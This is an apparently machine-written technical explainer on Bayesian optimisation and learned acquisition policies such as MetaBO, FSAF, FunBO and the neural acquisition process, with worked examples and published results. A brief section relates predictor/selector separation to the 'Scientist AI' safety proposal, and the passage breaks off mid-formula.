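# Learned policies that choose experiments from a surrogate model's predictions: designs between predictor and agent

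## How Bayesian optimisation separates predicting from choosing

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a slow or expensive experiment in few trials. The input may be the settings of a machine-learning program, the dimensions of an engineering part or the composition of a drug, and one trial may take hours. A probabilistic model, called the surrogate, predicts the outcome of an untried experiment and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A separate acquisition function uses both to score each candidate input, and the experimenter tries the highest-scoring candidate next.

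*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces Bayesian optimisation to work by Kushner, Žilinskas and Močkus in the 1960s and 1970s. The method became widely known among engineers in 1998 and among machine-learning researchers in 2012, when Snoek and colleagues showed that it could tune deep neural networks. It is usually used for problems with at most about twenty input dimensions and a budget of a few hundred trials. The objective function (the unknown relation between input and outcome) is a black box, which means that each trial gives an outcome but no gradient.

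For most of that history, people have written the acquisition function as a formula. Some recent designs replace the formula with a trained network, and others train a single network both to predict outcomes and to choose experiments. It is unclear when such a system stops being a predictor with a rule attached and becomes an agent, meaning something that acts towards a goal. The distinction may reflect a real difference in how the systems work, or it may be arbitrary.

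### Once round the loop

The loop starts with a handful of trials spread over the input space, often at random. From these results, the surrogate gives a probability distribution for the outcome at every untried input. The selector, which is whatever part of the system makes the choice, scores the candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The experimenter runs that trial, adds the result to the data and updates the surrogate. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The experimenter then reports either the best input tried or the input with the highest predicted outcome. Scoring a candidate takes few resources compared with running a trial, so the selector can score a great many candidates before picking one.

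The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP). It treats the outcomes at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs correlate: strongly for inputs close together, weakly for inputs far apart. Conditioning on the data then gives a normal distribution at each new input x. Its centre is the posterior mean μ(x) and its spread is the posterior variance σ²(x), whose square root σ(x) is the standard deviation. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free trials, the formulas are

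μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

where y lists the outcomes so far, the matrix K holds the kernel values between the inputs already tried, and the vector k holds the kernel values between those inputs and x.

With a single observation, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose one trial gave an outcome of 1.0, the prior variance is 1 everywhere, and the kernel gives a nearby input a correlation of 0.8 with the one tried. The posterior mean at the nearby input is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. At a distant input with a correlation of 0.1, the mean is only 0.1 and the standard deviation is almost 1.

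The formula for the variance, unlike the one for the mean, does not include the outcomes y. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that a selector that always tries the most uncertain input therefore picks the same sequence of trials whatever their outcomes, as long as the kernel stays fixed. This works well for mapping a function but wastes trials when the goal is to find its peak.

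Researchers commonly compare selectors by simple regret, the gap between the true best outcome and the best outcome found so far. If the true maximum is 1.5 and the best trial has reached 1.0, simple regret is 0.5, and a failed experiment does not increase it. Cumulative regret, which Srinivas and colleagues analyse, adds up the shortfall of every trial. It suits problems such as choosing advertisements, where each poor choice loses money. Computing either quantity requires the true maximum, which nobody knows in a real run. Developers can know it in a simulation, so they can use simple regret as a training signal there.

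### The same predictions, different choices

Expected improvement is the most widely used acquisition function, and Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. One trial remains, and afterwards the experimenter must report an input that she has actually tried. If the best outcome so far is f⁺, a trial at x improves on it by f(x) − f⁺ when that difference is positive and by nothing otherwise. The value of f(x) is unknown, but the surrogate supplies its distribution, so one can average the improvement over that distribution. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, give the result in closed form:

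EI(x) = (μ(x) − f⁺) Φ(Z) + σ(x) φ(Z), with Z = (μ(x) − f⁺) / σ(x)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The score is zero where σ(x) is zero, and it rises with the mean and the standard deviation.

The upper confidence bound is simpler still. It adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the mean:

UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x)

The user sets κ, and a larger value directs the search towards unexplored inputs. Srinivas and colleagues proved that if κ grows slowly on a certain schedule, the average regret per trial tends to zero with high probability for commonly used kernels, provided that the objective meets the GP's smoothness assumptions. A rule that picks the input with the highest predicted mean and ignores uncertainty has no such guarantee. They call this rule "too greedy too soon", and it tends to get stuck at a local maximum.

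Suppose the best result so far is 1.0 and two candidates remain. Candidate A has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Candidate B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For A, Z is 0, so the first term of expected improvement is zero and the score is 0.1 × 0.399, or about 0.040. For B, Z is −0.4, and the score is −0.2 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.368, or about 0.115. Expected improvement picks B, even though the surrogate predicts a worse outcome for it. B has about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 1.3, compared with roughly one chance in seven hundred for A.

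| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| Probability of improvement | 0.50 | 0.34 | A |
| Expected improvement | 0.040 | 0.115 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 0.25 | 1.025 | 0.925 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | B |

Probability of improvement, the oldest of these rules, scores a candidate only by its chance of beating the current best, regardless of the size of the improvement. Small changes to a rule's settings can change which candidate it picks. If the improvement must be at least 0.1, B overtakes A, with a probability of 0.27 against 0.16. The upper confidence bound switches from A to B as κ rises above 0.5.

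The surrogate is the same in every row of the table. The rule, not the predictions, determines how much a large gain is worth compared with a likely small one. Brochu and colleagues show the same effect over a whole run with a full GP, where three rules start from the same two data points and soon select different inputs.

One can also keep the selection rule and replace the surrogate. A GP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, which makes long runs impractical. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) replaced the GP with a neural network that has a Bayesian last layer. It kept expected improvement as the rule, and computing time grew only linearly. With rectified linear units, a standard type of network unit, the uncertainty estimates became far too large and the optimiser explored excessively, although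 its rule had not changed. Switching to a different unit fixed this. Odd choices of experiment in a hybrid therefore do not by themselves show that the selector is at fault.

Expected improvement is optimal, given the surrogate, when exactly one trial remains, but with more trials to come, a selector might do better to use one to learn where to look next. In principle, dynamic programming gives the best choice at every step by working backwards from the last trial, but Frazier notes that the computation is extremely hard except in small cases. This difficulty is a reason to consider training a selector instead of deriving one.

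### Training on rewards and training on predictions

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system that makes a series of choices. At each step the system receives a state, which describes its current situation. A policy, here a neural network, takes the state as input and gives a probability for each available action. The environment responds to the chosen action with a new state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards and the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore still be a good choice if it leads to better rewards later. In optimisation, the state is what the surrogate predicts, the action is the next experiment, and a rollout is one complete optimisation run. *Meta-Learning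 Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (Volpp, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called MetaBO, in which the reward is the negative of simple regret. The update to the network's weights is a reward gradient, because the developers compute it from how well the network's own choices turned out.

Neural processes are networks that take a dataset as input and return predictions. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original version, in which a first network converts each observed pair of input and outcome into a vector. The system averages these vectors, so the order of the observations makes no difference. A second network takes the average and a new input and returns a mean and a variance, the same two numbers that a GP supplies. For training, the developers draw a function at random, reveal some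 of its points, and adjust the weights to raise the probability that the network assigns to the true outcomes, including those it has not seen. A trained network handles a new dataset in one pass, and the computation required grows linearly with the number of points. Unlike a GP's predictions, those a neural process makes from different datasets are not guaranteed to be consistent with a single prior.

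Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, connected this kind of training to Bayesian statistics. Their prior-data fitted networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, trained entirely on artificial datasets drawn from a prior that the developer picks. They prove that the training loss equals, up to a constant, the average divergence between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. For a GP with fixed settings, the exact answer is available, and the network's confidence intervals are almost indistinguishable from the exact ones by eye. When the settings are uncertain and no exact answer exists, the network came closer to the right predictions than the two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than either.

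A neural process's accuracy depends on the functions it was trained on. In *Transformer Neural Processes*, Nguyen and Grover (2022) report that their transformers beat earlier neural processes by a large margin on several tasks, including Bayesian optimisation. For their regression test, they trained on functions from a GP with a standard smooth kernel. On new functions from that kernel, their best variant reached a log-likelihood of 1.63, compared with 0.82 for the best earlier model. On functions from a periodic kernel, the same variant's score fell to −2.26, below an older model's −0.96. Anyone who replaces a GP with such a network ought to check that the training functions resemble the real problem.

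The network never chooses an experiment during this training, so the results of a choice never affect its weights. A selector trained by reinforcement learning may have the same architecture and even receive the same input data, but its training signal measures the results of its decisions instead of the accuracy of its predictions.

### Why the split matters

Some AI safety researchers also propose separating predicting from choosing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gravest risks of advanced AI come from systems that pursue goals, and proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing any. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. A trained model, the Predictor, estimates only the probability that a statement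 is true. Its training is meant to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of deploying a model's outputs never influence which model training produces. Any agency the system needs goes into the Scaffold, explicit, auditable code that decides how to use the Predictor's estimates.

Science also requires deciding which experiments to run. The 2025 paper claims that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, and that this removes the need for reinforcement-learning agents in scientific discovery. Textbook Bayesian optimisation is a small working example. The surrogate plays the Predictor's role, and expected improvement, a one-line formula, is the scaffolding that turns its predictions into a choice of experiment. But such formulas account for only the next trial, and a laboratory with a tight budget has good reason to replace them with a trained selector that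 performs better. The 2026 safety argument concerns only the Predictor, so it would not cover that selector, and its abstract acknowledges that the guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system.

Using a fixed rule to choose experiments does not fully settle whether a system is an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a system that designs experiments to reduce uncertainty must not be able to tamper with the sources of its information. They also described how their predictor could be turned into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. The optimisation loop does much the same whenever it adds the result of a chosen trial to the dataset, yet few people would call a GP with expected improvement an agent in any worrying sense. If feedback were the only test for agency, every design in the following table that runs in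 a loop would count as an agent. A useful test therefore needs further criteria, such as what makes the choice and where that part came from.

| Design | What predicts | What chooses the next experiment | Origin of the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook Bayesian optimisation | A GP or another surrogate | A fixed rule such as expected improvement | People wrote the formula |
| MetaBO | A GP | A neural acquisition function that takes the GP's means and standard deviations as input | Reinforcement learning on cheap simulated or past problems |
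| Joint model, such as the neural acquisition process | One transformer | A second output of the same transformer | Training on predictions and on rewards together |
| Prediction-only network | A neural process or prior-data fitted network | A fixed rule, or a prediction of where the best input lies | People wrote the rule or the query; no reward gradient |
| Scientist AI (a proposal) | The Predictor | The Scaffold | People write and audit the code |

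## Training a selector on Gaussian-process means and variances

A trained selector is worth building when similar problems recur. An engineer may tune the same controller on machines of slightly different weight, or the same learning program on one dataset after another. Expected improvement uses nothing learned from earlier runs. MetaBO keeps the GP but adds a neural acquisition function. Volpp and colleagues trained this function on a family of related functions so that it could use what they have in common.

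The developer first has to assemble that family of functions. Training takes thousands of trials, so each trial must use few resources. Volpp and colleagues used simulations of a machine, stored results from earlier tuning, and textbook test functions that they shifted and rescaled at random. Each rollout draws one function from the family. After training, the developer applies the network to the resource-intensive target problem with its weights fixed.

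### What the network receives

MetaBO's network scores one candidate at a time. For a candidate x, it receives the posterior mean and standard deviation at x, the location x itself, the number t of the current trial and the total budget T. It returns a single number:

score(x) = α(μ(x), σ(x), x, t, T)

The network has four hidden layers of 200 units each. Because the same network scores every candidate, the list of candidates can have any length, and the network can replace the expected-improvement calculation in an existing program.

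The trial number and the budget allow the selector to explore early and settle on the best region towards the end. Expected improvement uses neither, so the same predictions lead to the same choice on the second trial of thirty and on the last. The location allows the selector to learn where good results usually lie. MetaBO leaves the best outcome so far out of the selector's inputs, although expected improvement needs it.

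Networks are also sensitive to units. If someone multiplies every outcome by ten and adjusts the GP to match, every expected-improvement score grows tenfold, so the choice stays the same. A trained network may choose differently, because a mean of 10 may lie far outside its training data. Anyone who deploys one should rescale the outcomes to the range used in training.

### From scores to a trained policy

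During training, the selector has to vary its choices, or it would never find out whether a different trial pays better. Volpp and colleagues therefore treat the scores as logits, which means that they convert them into probabilities:

p(xᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the selector draws its next trial at random using these probabilities. In real use it picks the candidate with the highest score, as with any other acquisition function.

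A continuous input space has infinitely many candidates, so the developer must decide which ones to score. MetaBO first scores a coarse, evenly spread grid (a Sobol grid) of 1,000 points for two inputs and 10,000 for four. It then searches for higher scores around the five best grid points and adds the five peaks it finds to the candidates. The grid ensures that distant regions are still considered. The added peaks let the selector choose points that fall between the grid points, and their locations shift as the network and the data change.

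Because the reward is negative simple regret, −R, a poor trial lowers the total reward only slightly if it leads to better ones. For example, one run might have a regret of 0.4 in all four trials, while another starts worse, at 0.5, but then has 0.1 in the other three. With MetaBO's discount factor of 0.98, the first run's rewards sum to −1.55 and the second's to −0.79. Volpp and colleagues used −log₁₀ R instead where the true maximum was known exactly. Cutting regret from 0.1 to 0.01 then raises the reward as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1, which encourages high precision. For the other tasks they approximated the maximum, for instance with a grid search.

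They trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy carries out a batch of rollouts, 1,200 trials in all. For each choice, the algorithm computes an advantage A, which is how much better the rest of the run went than a second network had predicted. PPO then makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far one batch can change the policy. If ρ is the new probability of a choice divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

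min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. MetaBO sets ε to 0.15. A good choice that had a probability of 24 per cent therefore earns no further credit once its probability passes about 28 per cent.

The second network receives only t and T. It predicts how regret usually develops at that stage of a run, so its prediction is the same for easy and hard functions. Volpp and colleagues found these inputs informative enough. Training took between half an hour and ten hours on ten processors and one graphics card.

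The published tests used GP hyperparameters fitted in advance on the test functions as well as the training functions. All the methods compared had this advantage. Someone with a new problem has to estimate the hyperparameters from a few trials, so the means and standard deviations that reach the network may be less reliable than in those tests.

### Training a value estimate instead

*Reinforced Few-Shot Acquisition Function Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Hsieh, Hsieh and Liu, 2021) describes FSAF, which uses a different kind of reinforcement learning. Its network estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the total discounted reward that will follow if the selector takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The selector takes the action with the highest Q-value, just as it would take the candidate with the highest acquisition score, so a Q-network can serve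 as an acquisition function without any conversion. Unlike MetaBO's scores, which only express preferences between candidates, a Q-value is a forecast of reward over the rest of the run, so a developer can compare it with the reward actually received.

FSAF's network receives four inputs: the posterior mean, the standard deviation, the best outcome so far and the fraction t/T of the budget already used. It does not receive the location. Training relies on a consistency condition. If the Q-values are right, then on average

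Q(s, a) = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this trial and s′ is the state after it. The algorithm measures the squared difference between the two sides and changes the weights to reduce it.

Hsieh and colleagues wanted a selector that could adapt to a new family of functions from one to five examples. A common method for this is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that can be adapted to any of the training tasks in a few gradient steps. When MAML was combined with a standard deep Q-network (DQN) and trained on random functions drawn from GPs, it reached lower regret than expected improvement. On standard benchmark functions, however, its regret was much higher than expected improvement's, even after adapting to five examples of each. Hsieh and colleagues call this overfitting, but the test functions were also of a different type from the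 training functions, which may explain part of the gap.

Their remedy has three parts:

- FSAF trains five Q-networks instead of one. Each update moves all of them towards lower error and also pushes their weights apart, so that they do not collapse into copies of one another.
- A prior favours networks that make the same choices as a fixed rule, in this case expected improvement. The developers record which trials expected improvement would pick and reward the networks for giving those trials a high probability. They used such a batch of demonstrations in only about one update in 128.
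- A different loss function governs the search for starting weights. It compares the weights after five adaptation steps with the weights after one more step, and moves the starting point so that the two come closer together.

Hsieh and colleagues then removed these parts one at a time. Without the demonstrations, training began more slowly and varied more. With the ordinary Q-learning error instead of the new loss function, training made almost no progress. With one network instead of five, the training curve hardly changed, but the results on test functions were much worse. Developers who watched only the training reward could not have told which selector was better, so they need to test on functions held back from training, preferably of a different type, before deployment.

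### What the location input gains and costs

Before the first trial, a GP with a constant prior mean and a standard kernel predicts the same mean and standard deviation everywhere. A network without the location input therefore gives every candidate the same score, so its first choice is arbitrary. A network that also receives each candidate's location can start in the region where earlier problems had their best results. For example, if the good settings for every machine in a family lie in one corner of the input space, only this second network can learn to start there.

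The drawback is that the number of inputs fixes the size of the network's input layer, so a selector trained on problems with two inputs cannot run on one with three. What the selector has learned about location can also mislead it if the good region moves.

Volpp and colleagues trained a version of MetaBO without the location input on random three-dimensional functions from a GP, then ran it unchanged in three, four and five dimensions. It did at least as well as expected improvement in all of them. These functions share little structure beyond a limit on how quickly they vary, so a location input would not have helped. Neither team reports testing one selector with and without the location on the same family of structured functions, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

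### Results on familiar functions

Volpp and colleagues' main synthetic test used three textbook functions with two or three inputs (Branin, Goldstein–Price and Hartmann-3). They made variants of each function by shifting it at random by up to a tenth of the width of the input space and rescaling its outcomes by up to 10 per cent. They compared methods by their median simple regret over 100 new variants, with 30 trials per run. The main competitor was an earlier method, the transfer acquisition framework (TAF), which stores a separate GP for each past problem and adds the improvements those GPs predict to the expected improvement on the new problem. MetaBO and TAF learned from the same 50 past problems.

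MetaBO beat expected improvement by a clear margin, particularly early in the run. TAF often started better than MetaBO, but MetaBO overtook it after a few trials. Volpp and colleagues suggest that the network uses its first trials to identify which variant it is optimizing. They showed that it did this on simple two-bump functions designed for the purpose.

To test whether the network had merely memorised good locations and added something like a fixed rule, the MetaBO paper compares it with two selectors that do exactly that. One combines a map of past optima with an upper confidence bound, and the other sometimes tries a past optimum and otherwise uses expected improvement. Neither surpassed MetaBO, even with their settings tuned on the test functions themselves. A 30-trial run of MetaBO on Branin took only about 0.6 seconds of computing, compared with 0.13 seconds for expected improvement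 and between 13 and 120 seconds for TAF, depending on the version and the amount of stored data.

The hyperparameter test used stored results from 50 datasets for two learning algorithms, with 144 settings for a support vector machine and 108 for AdaBoost. Volpp and colleagues trained MetaBO on 35 of the datasets and tested it on the other 15. MetaBO found good settings in fewer trials than expected improvement or TAF for both algorithms. Each candidate list is short enough to search exhaustively, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well each method searches it, but 15 test datasets are a small sample.

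The most demanding test used a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of a motor-driven arm. The task was to keep the rod balanced upright for five seconds. The four inputs were the controller's gains, which set how strongly the motor responds to the position and speed of the arm and the rod. Volpp and colleagues trained MetaBO in a simple simulation without friction. They varied the two masses and two lengths between 75 and 125 per cent of the values measured on the real machine.

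On the hardware, MetaBO needed fewer than ten trials in each of ten runs to find controller gains that stabilised the pendulum. Expected improvement and TAF did not reliably find such gains within 25 trials. TAF also had information about where good gains lie, learned from 100 simulated pendula, but it explored too much. MetaBO performed strongly on Branin after training on a small number of past problems, but the pendulum required many more. A laboratory with a fast simulator can supply that many, but one with only a few dozen past experiments probably cannot.

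### Outside the training range

Volpp and colleagues also ran the pendulum selector on simulated machines with other masses and lengths. They drew the values from a series of ranges, each 20 percentage points wide, and counted the trials MetaBO needed to reach a regret of 1.0, roughly the level at which the real pendulum stays up. When a range started at 50 per cent of the measured values or lower, MetaBO did not reach that regret within 30 trials. It performed better on heavy, long pendula than on light, short ones, which move faster and are harder to balance. Failure therefore depends on how much the relation between gains and performance changes, not on distance from the training range alone. Volpp and colleagues report a similar pattern for the textbook functions, and stress that they intended MetaBO for functions inside its training range. That condition is realistic for a machine whose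 properties can be measured.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the pretrained network that Volpp and colleagues had published, which had learned from smooth three-dimensional GP functions, on quite different problems. It did poorly on benchmark functions with many local peaks and better on smooth ones. They also tested it on five real datasets, in which the selector searches a list of recorded cases for the best one. FSAF adapted to one example function for each dataset. MetaBO-T, a further version of the pretrained network, received 100 more rounds of training on the same example. The table gives the median simple regret at the end of the run, multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

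| Dataset (number of inputs) | Expected improvement | MetaBO | MetaBO-T | FSAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid stability (12) | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.74 | 0.60 |
| Air quality (14) | 15.00 | 17.00 | 16.00 | 6.00 |
| XGBoost hyperparameters (6) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Oil-well depth (4) | 0.00 | 1.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Asteroid diameter (12) | 0.00 | 10.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MetaBO ended behind expected improvement on all five datasets. Extra training improved results on three datasets and worsened them on two. FSAF beat expected improvement on two, tied on two and lost on one, a modest advantage over a formula that needs no training. Its clearest success was on the air quality dataset, where it also beat the other fixed rules in the comparison.

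Median regret can be low even when some runs end badly. Hsieh and colleagues also tested on random three-dimensional functions with a repeating pattern. On one such family, the median regret after 50 trials was about 0.01 for FSAF, MetaBO and expected improvement. At the 75th percentile, which a quarter of runs matched or exceeded, regret was 0.39 for FSAF and 0.30 for MetaBO, compared with 0.06 for expected improvement. For a laboratory that will run its optimisation only once, the 75th percentile matters as much as the median.

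### Reruns of MetaBO by other groups

The most careful independent rerun of MetaBO is in *FunBO*, by Aglietti, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024). They ran the published MetaBO code as a competitor to their own method, which searches for acquisition functions in the form of computer programs. They changed the setup so that all methods chose from the same fixed grid, without MetaBO's search for higher scores between grid points, and every run started from the worst point on the grid.

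Their results only partly agree with the original ones. On the two hyperparameter tasks, one of their programs beat the fixed rules and did slightly worse than MetaBO, which supports the claim that MetaBO outperforms fixed rules there. On random three-dimensional GP functions, another program matched expected improvement and beat MetaBO. MetaBO therefore did worse than expected improvement on the kind of function where Volpp and colleagues had found it at least as good. Removing the local search may explain some of the difference, because a coarse grid hurts a selector trained to make precise choices more than one that never made them.

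In a second attempt, Ramezani (2023) rebuilt MetaBO for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Replacing The Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization by a Neural Network*, and saw no sign of learning over 50,000 training steps. The resulting selector was no better than the standard rules on a simple convex function and clearly worse on GP functions. Training with the original code on a new objective function did not increase the reward either. Ramezani, who had ten weeks and little experience of reinforcement learning, blames the implementation rather than the idea, so the thesis is weak evidence against MetaBO. It does suggest that a newcomer would need to do considerable work to train such a selector with an off-the-shelf reinforcement-learning package.

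### Choosing among fixed rules

A more cautious design keeps the formulas and trains a policy only to switch between them. *Robust Bayesian optimization with reinforcement learned acquisition functions* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, RLABO. At each trial, its policy picks one of five values for κ in the upper confidence bound: 0, 1, about 2.6, about 6.6 or infinity. At 0 the formula uses only the predicted mean, and at infinity it uses only the uncertainty. The chosen formula then scores the candidates to select the experiment.

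The policy receives the length scale of the GP's kernel (the distance over which outcomes stay correlated), the number of observations, and how widely the observations are spread along each dimension. From these it can estimate how rugged the function is and how well the trials cover it. It does not receive the posterior mean or variance of any candidate, so it cannot favour a particular location. This limits both what it can learn and what can go wrong, since every trial is one that a known formula would have picked.

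Liu and colleagues also trained with PPO, but with a different reward. When a trial beats the best outcome so far, its reward is the improvement divided by ln(t + 1) + 1, where t is the trial number. The same improvement therefore earns about 38 per cent as much on trial 30 as on trial 1. Unlike MetaBO's reward, this reward is zero whenever a trial does not improve on the best outcome.

On five benchmark functions, the learned policy matched or beat all five fixed settings of κ. No single setting was best on every function. The most exploratory setting did best on rugged functions such as Eggholder and worst on simpler ones such as Ackley. The policy chose exploratory settings more often as the functions became more complicated. However, Liu and colleagues tested each policy on the function they had trained it on, and they acknowledge that they did not study generalisation. The experiment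 shows that PPO can find a good schedule for a known function, but there is no evidence yet that the schedule will carry over to a new one.

### Acquisition functions written as code

FunBO avoids the neural acquisition function altogether. Aglietti and colleagues use a large language model to write acquisition functions as short Python programs, and keep those that work well. The search starts from expected improvement. At each step, the system shows the language model two earlier programs in order of score and asks for a better one. It runs every program that works through complete optimisation runs on a set of training functions, and gives each run a score:

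score = (1 − remaining gap / initial gap) + (1 − trials needed / budget)

The gap is the distance between the best outcome found and the true optimum. A program that closes 90 per cent of the gap but never reaches the optimum scores 0.9, because the second term is zero. One that reaches the optimum after 10 of 30 trials scores about 1.67. The system keeps the programs in ten separate groups so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Every four hours, it discards the weaker half of the groups and restarts them from the survivors. At the end, it takes the top fifth of the programs and returns the one that does best on separate validation functions. Results still decide which program survives, but the language model's weights never change and no reward gradient passes through a network.

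FunBO's programs take the means, the variances and the best outcome so far as inputs, but not the locations, so they work in any number of dimensions. In one experiment, the search used three one-dimensional functions for training and a fourth for validation. Aglietti and colleagues then tested the best program on nine other functions with up to six inputs, where it converged quickly and accurately. On a very rugged function, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound got stuck after a few trials, while the program kept exploring and found the optimum. To test quick adaptation, they gave FunBO the same five examples of the Ackley function that FSAF used, and it found a program that outperformed FSAF.

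The search takes a lot of computation. Each experiment ran for 48 hours with five copies of the language model and 100 processors for each copy. The quality of the result also varied considerably between searches, and Aglietti and colleagues needed several searches to find a rule that worked across different types of function. MetaBO's longest training run took ten hours on far less hardware.

In return, one can read the result. The program from the search on random GP functions, which beat every competitor in four dimensions, ranks candidates by

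EI(x) / (1 + Z²σ(x))

once one drops a square that does not affect the order. EI and Z have the same meaning as in the formula for expected improvement. The denominator penalises candidates whose predicted mean lies many standard deviations from the best outcome so far, and the penalty grows with the uncertainty. For the two candidates in the earlier example, A keeps its score of 0.040 and B drops from 0.115 to 0.107, so the rule still picks B.

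The formula also has a weakness. Its penalty depends on the scale of the outcomes, because σ has units and Z does not. If someone records the same outcomes in units a hundred times smaller, A scores 3.99 and B scores 1.28, so the rule switches to A even though the experiment has not changed. Expected improvement would pick B in either case.

Other programs are harder to defend, such as the one that beat FSAF, which sets the scores of the first half of the candidate list to zero whatever the GP predicts. The program still did well in the test because the list is an evenly spread grid, so the remaining half covers the input space. On a list sorted by cost or temperature, the same line could rule out half of the possible experiments. A developer can quickly spot and delete that line, whereas a similar quirk in a network with four layers of 200 units could go unnoticed until a run went wrong.

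## Training prediction and selection together

In MetaBO and FSAF, rewards train only the selector, not the GP. The GP that predicts best on average may not lead to the best trials, because its kernel has to suit the whole input space, while finding the peak depends mostly on the regions where the peak might lie. Several designs therefore also use the reward gradient to train the predictor.

Published descriptions do not always make clear which designs train prediction and selection together. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) and *α-PFN* (2026) both list MetaBO among the methods that learn the surrogate and the acquisition function together, although the reward gradient never reaches MetaBO's GP. Classifying a design therefore requires checking which weights each training signal changes.

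### A fixed rule with a kernel trained on rewards

Iwata (2021), in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization*, kept the acquisition function fixed and trained the surrogate on rewards. The surrogate is a GP with a deep kernel. A small neural network g converts each input into a vector, and the kernel compares these vectors instead of the raw inputs:

k(x, x′) = c exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2η)

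Here c is the prior variance, and η sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Two documents with few words in common can have strongly correlated outcomes if g places them close together.

Developers usually train a deep kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the GP assigns to the observed outcomes. Iwata began this way and then switched to reinforcement learning. In each rollout, the GP and the fixed rule choose ten trials on a randomly drawn training task. Training reduces the simple regret, summed over the trials. The formulas for the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the acquisition function are differentiable, so the gradient passes from the scores back through the rule and the GP to the weights of g.

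Iwata tried three fixed rules: expected improvement, the upper confidence bound and a rule based on mutual information, which scores a candidate by

μ(x) + √ν (√(σ²(x) + ξ) − √ξ)

where ν is a constant and ξ is the sum of the posterior variances of the inputs already chosen. With ν = 1 and a variance of 1, the bonus for uncertainty is 1 when ξ is 0 but only about 0.24 when ξ is 4, so exploration fades during the run.

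The tests simulated a recommendation system. Starting from one rated document, the optimiser had to search 500 candidates for the document closest to a hidden target. Iwata used collections of news stories, conference papers and web pages, with 20 to 100 training tasks and 50 test tasks for each. The kernel trained on rewards had the lowest average regret in every comparison.

The most informative comparison was with the same deep kernel trained only on marginal likelihood, because it used the same rules and only the training signal differed. With the mutual-information rule and 20 training tasks, the kernel trained on rewards was ahead after the first few trials, but the two were almost level by the end. On the news stories, the reward-trained kernel took about 15 minutes to train, compared with two minutes for the other. Iwata's kernel also beat MetaBO, but MetaBO used a GP with an ordinary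 kernel in that test, so the deep kernel may account for some of the difference.

The rule takes the GP's mean and variance as input, so training can change the choices only by changing the predictions. Suppose training multiplies the prior variance and any noise variance by 16. Every posterior mean stays the same, and every posterior standard deviation quadruples. In the earlier example, the upper confidence bound with κ = 0.25 then gives A a score of 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.10 and B a score of 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.30. These are the scores that κ = 1 gave with the original predictions. If the developer has set κ too low, reward training can compensate by overstating the uncertainty. Iwata measured only regret, so it is unknown whether the trained kernels did this.

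### The neural acquisition process

*End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) replaced both the GP and the formula with one transformer, the neural acquisition process (NAP). NAP takes the trials so far, the trial number t, the budget T and a list of candidate inputs. It outputs an acquisition score for each candidate and a predicted distribution of the outcome, represented as a histogram with 1,000 bins.

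A transformer processes a collection of vectors called tokens. NAP makes one token for each past trial by adding a vector for the input to a vector for the outcome. A candidate's token contains only the input vector, because its outcome is still unknown. The tokens exchange information through attention. A mask lets the tokens for past trials use information from one another, and lets each candidate's token use information from itself and the past trials, but not from other candidates.

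With this mask, adding a candidate to the list does not change the other candidates' scores, as is also true of expected improvement. NAP also omits the positional encoding that tells most transformers the order of their tokens, so the order of the past trials makes no difference. A GP has both properties automatically, but a transformer has to be designed to have them.

NAP turns its scores into choices in the same way as MetaBO. Training maximises

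J + λL

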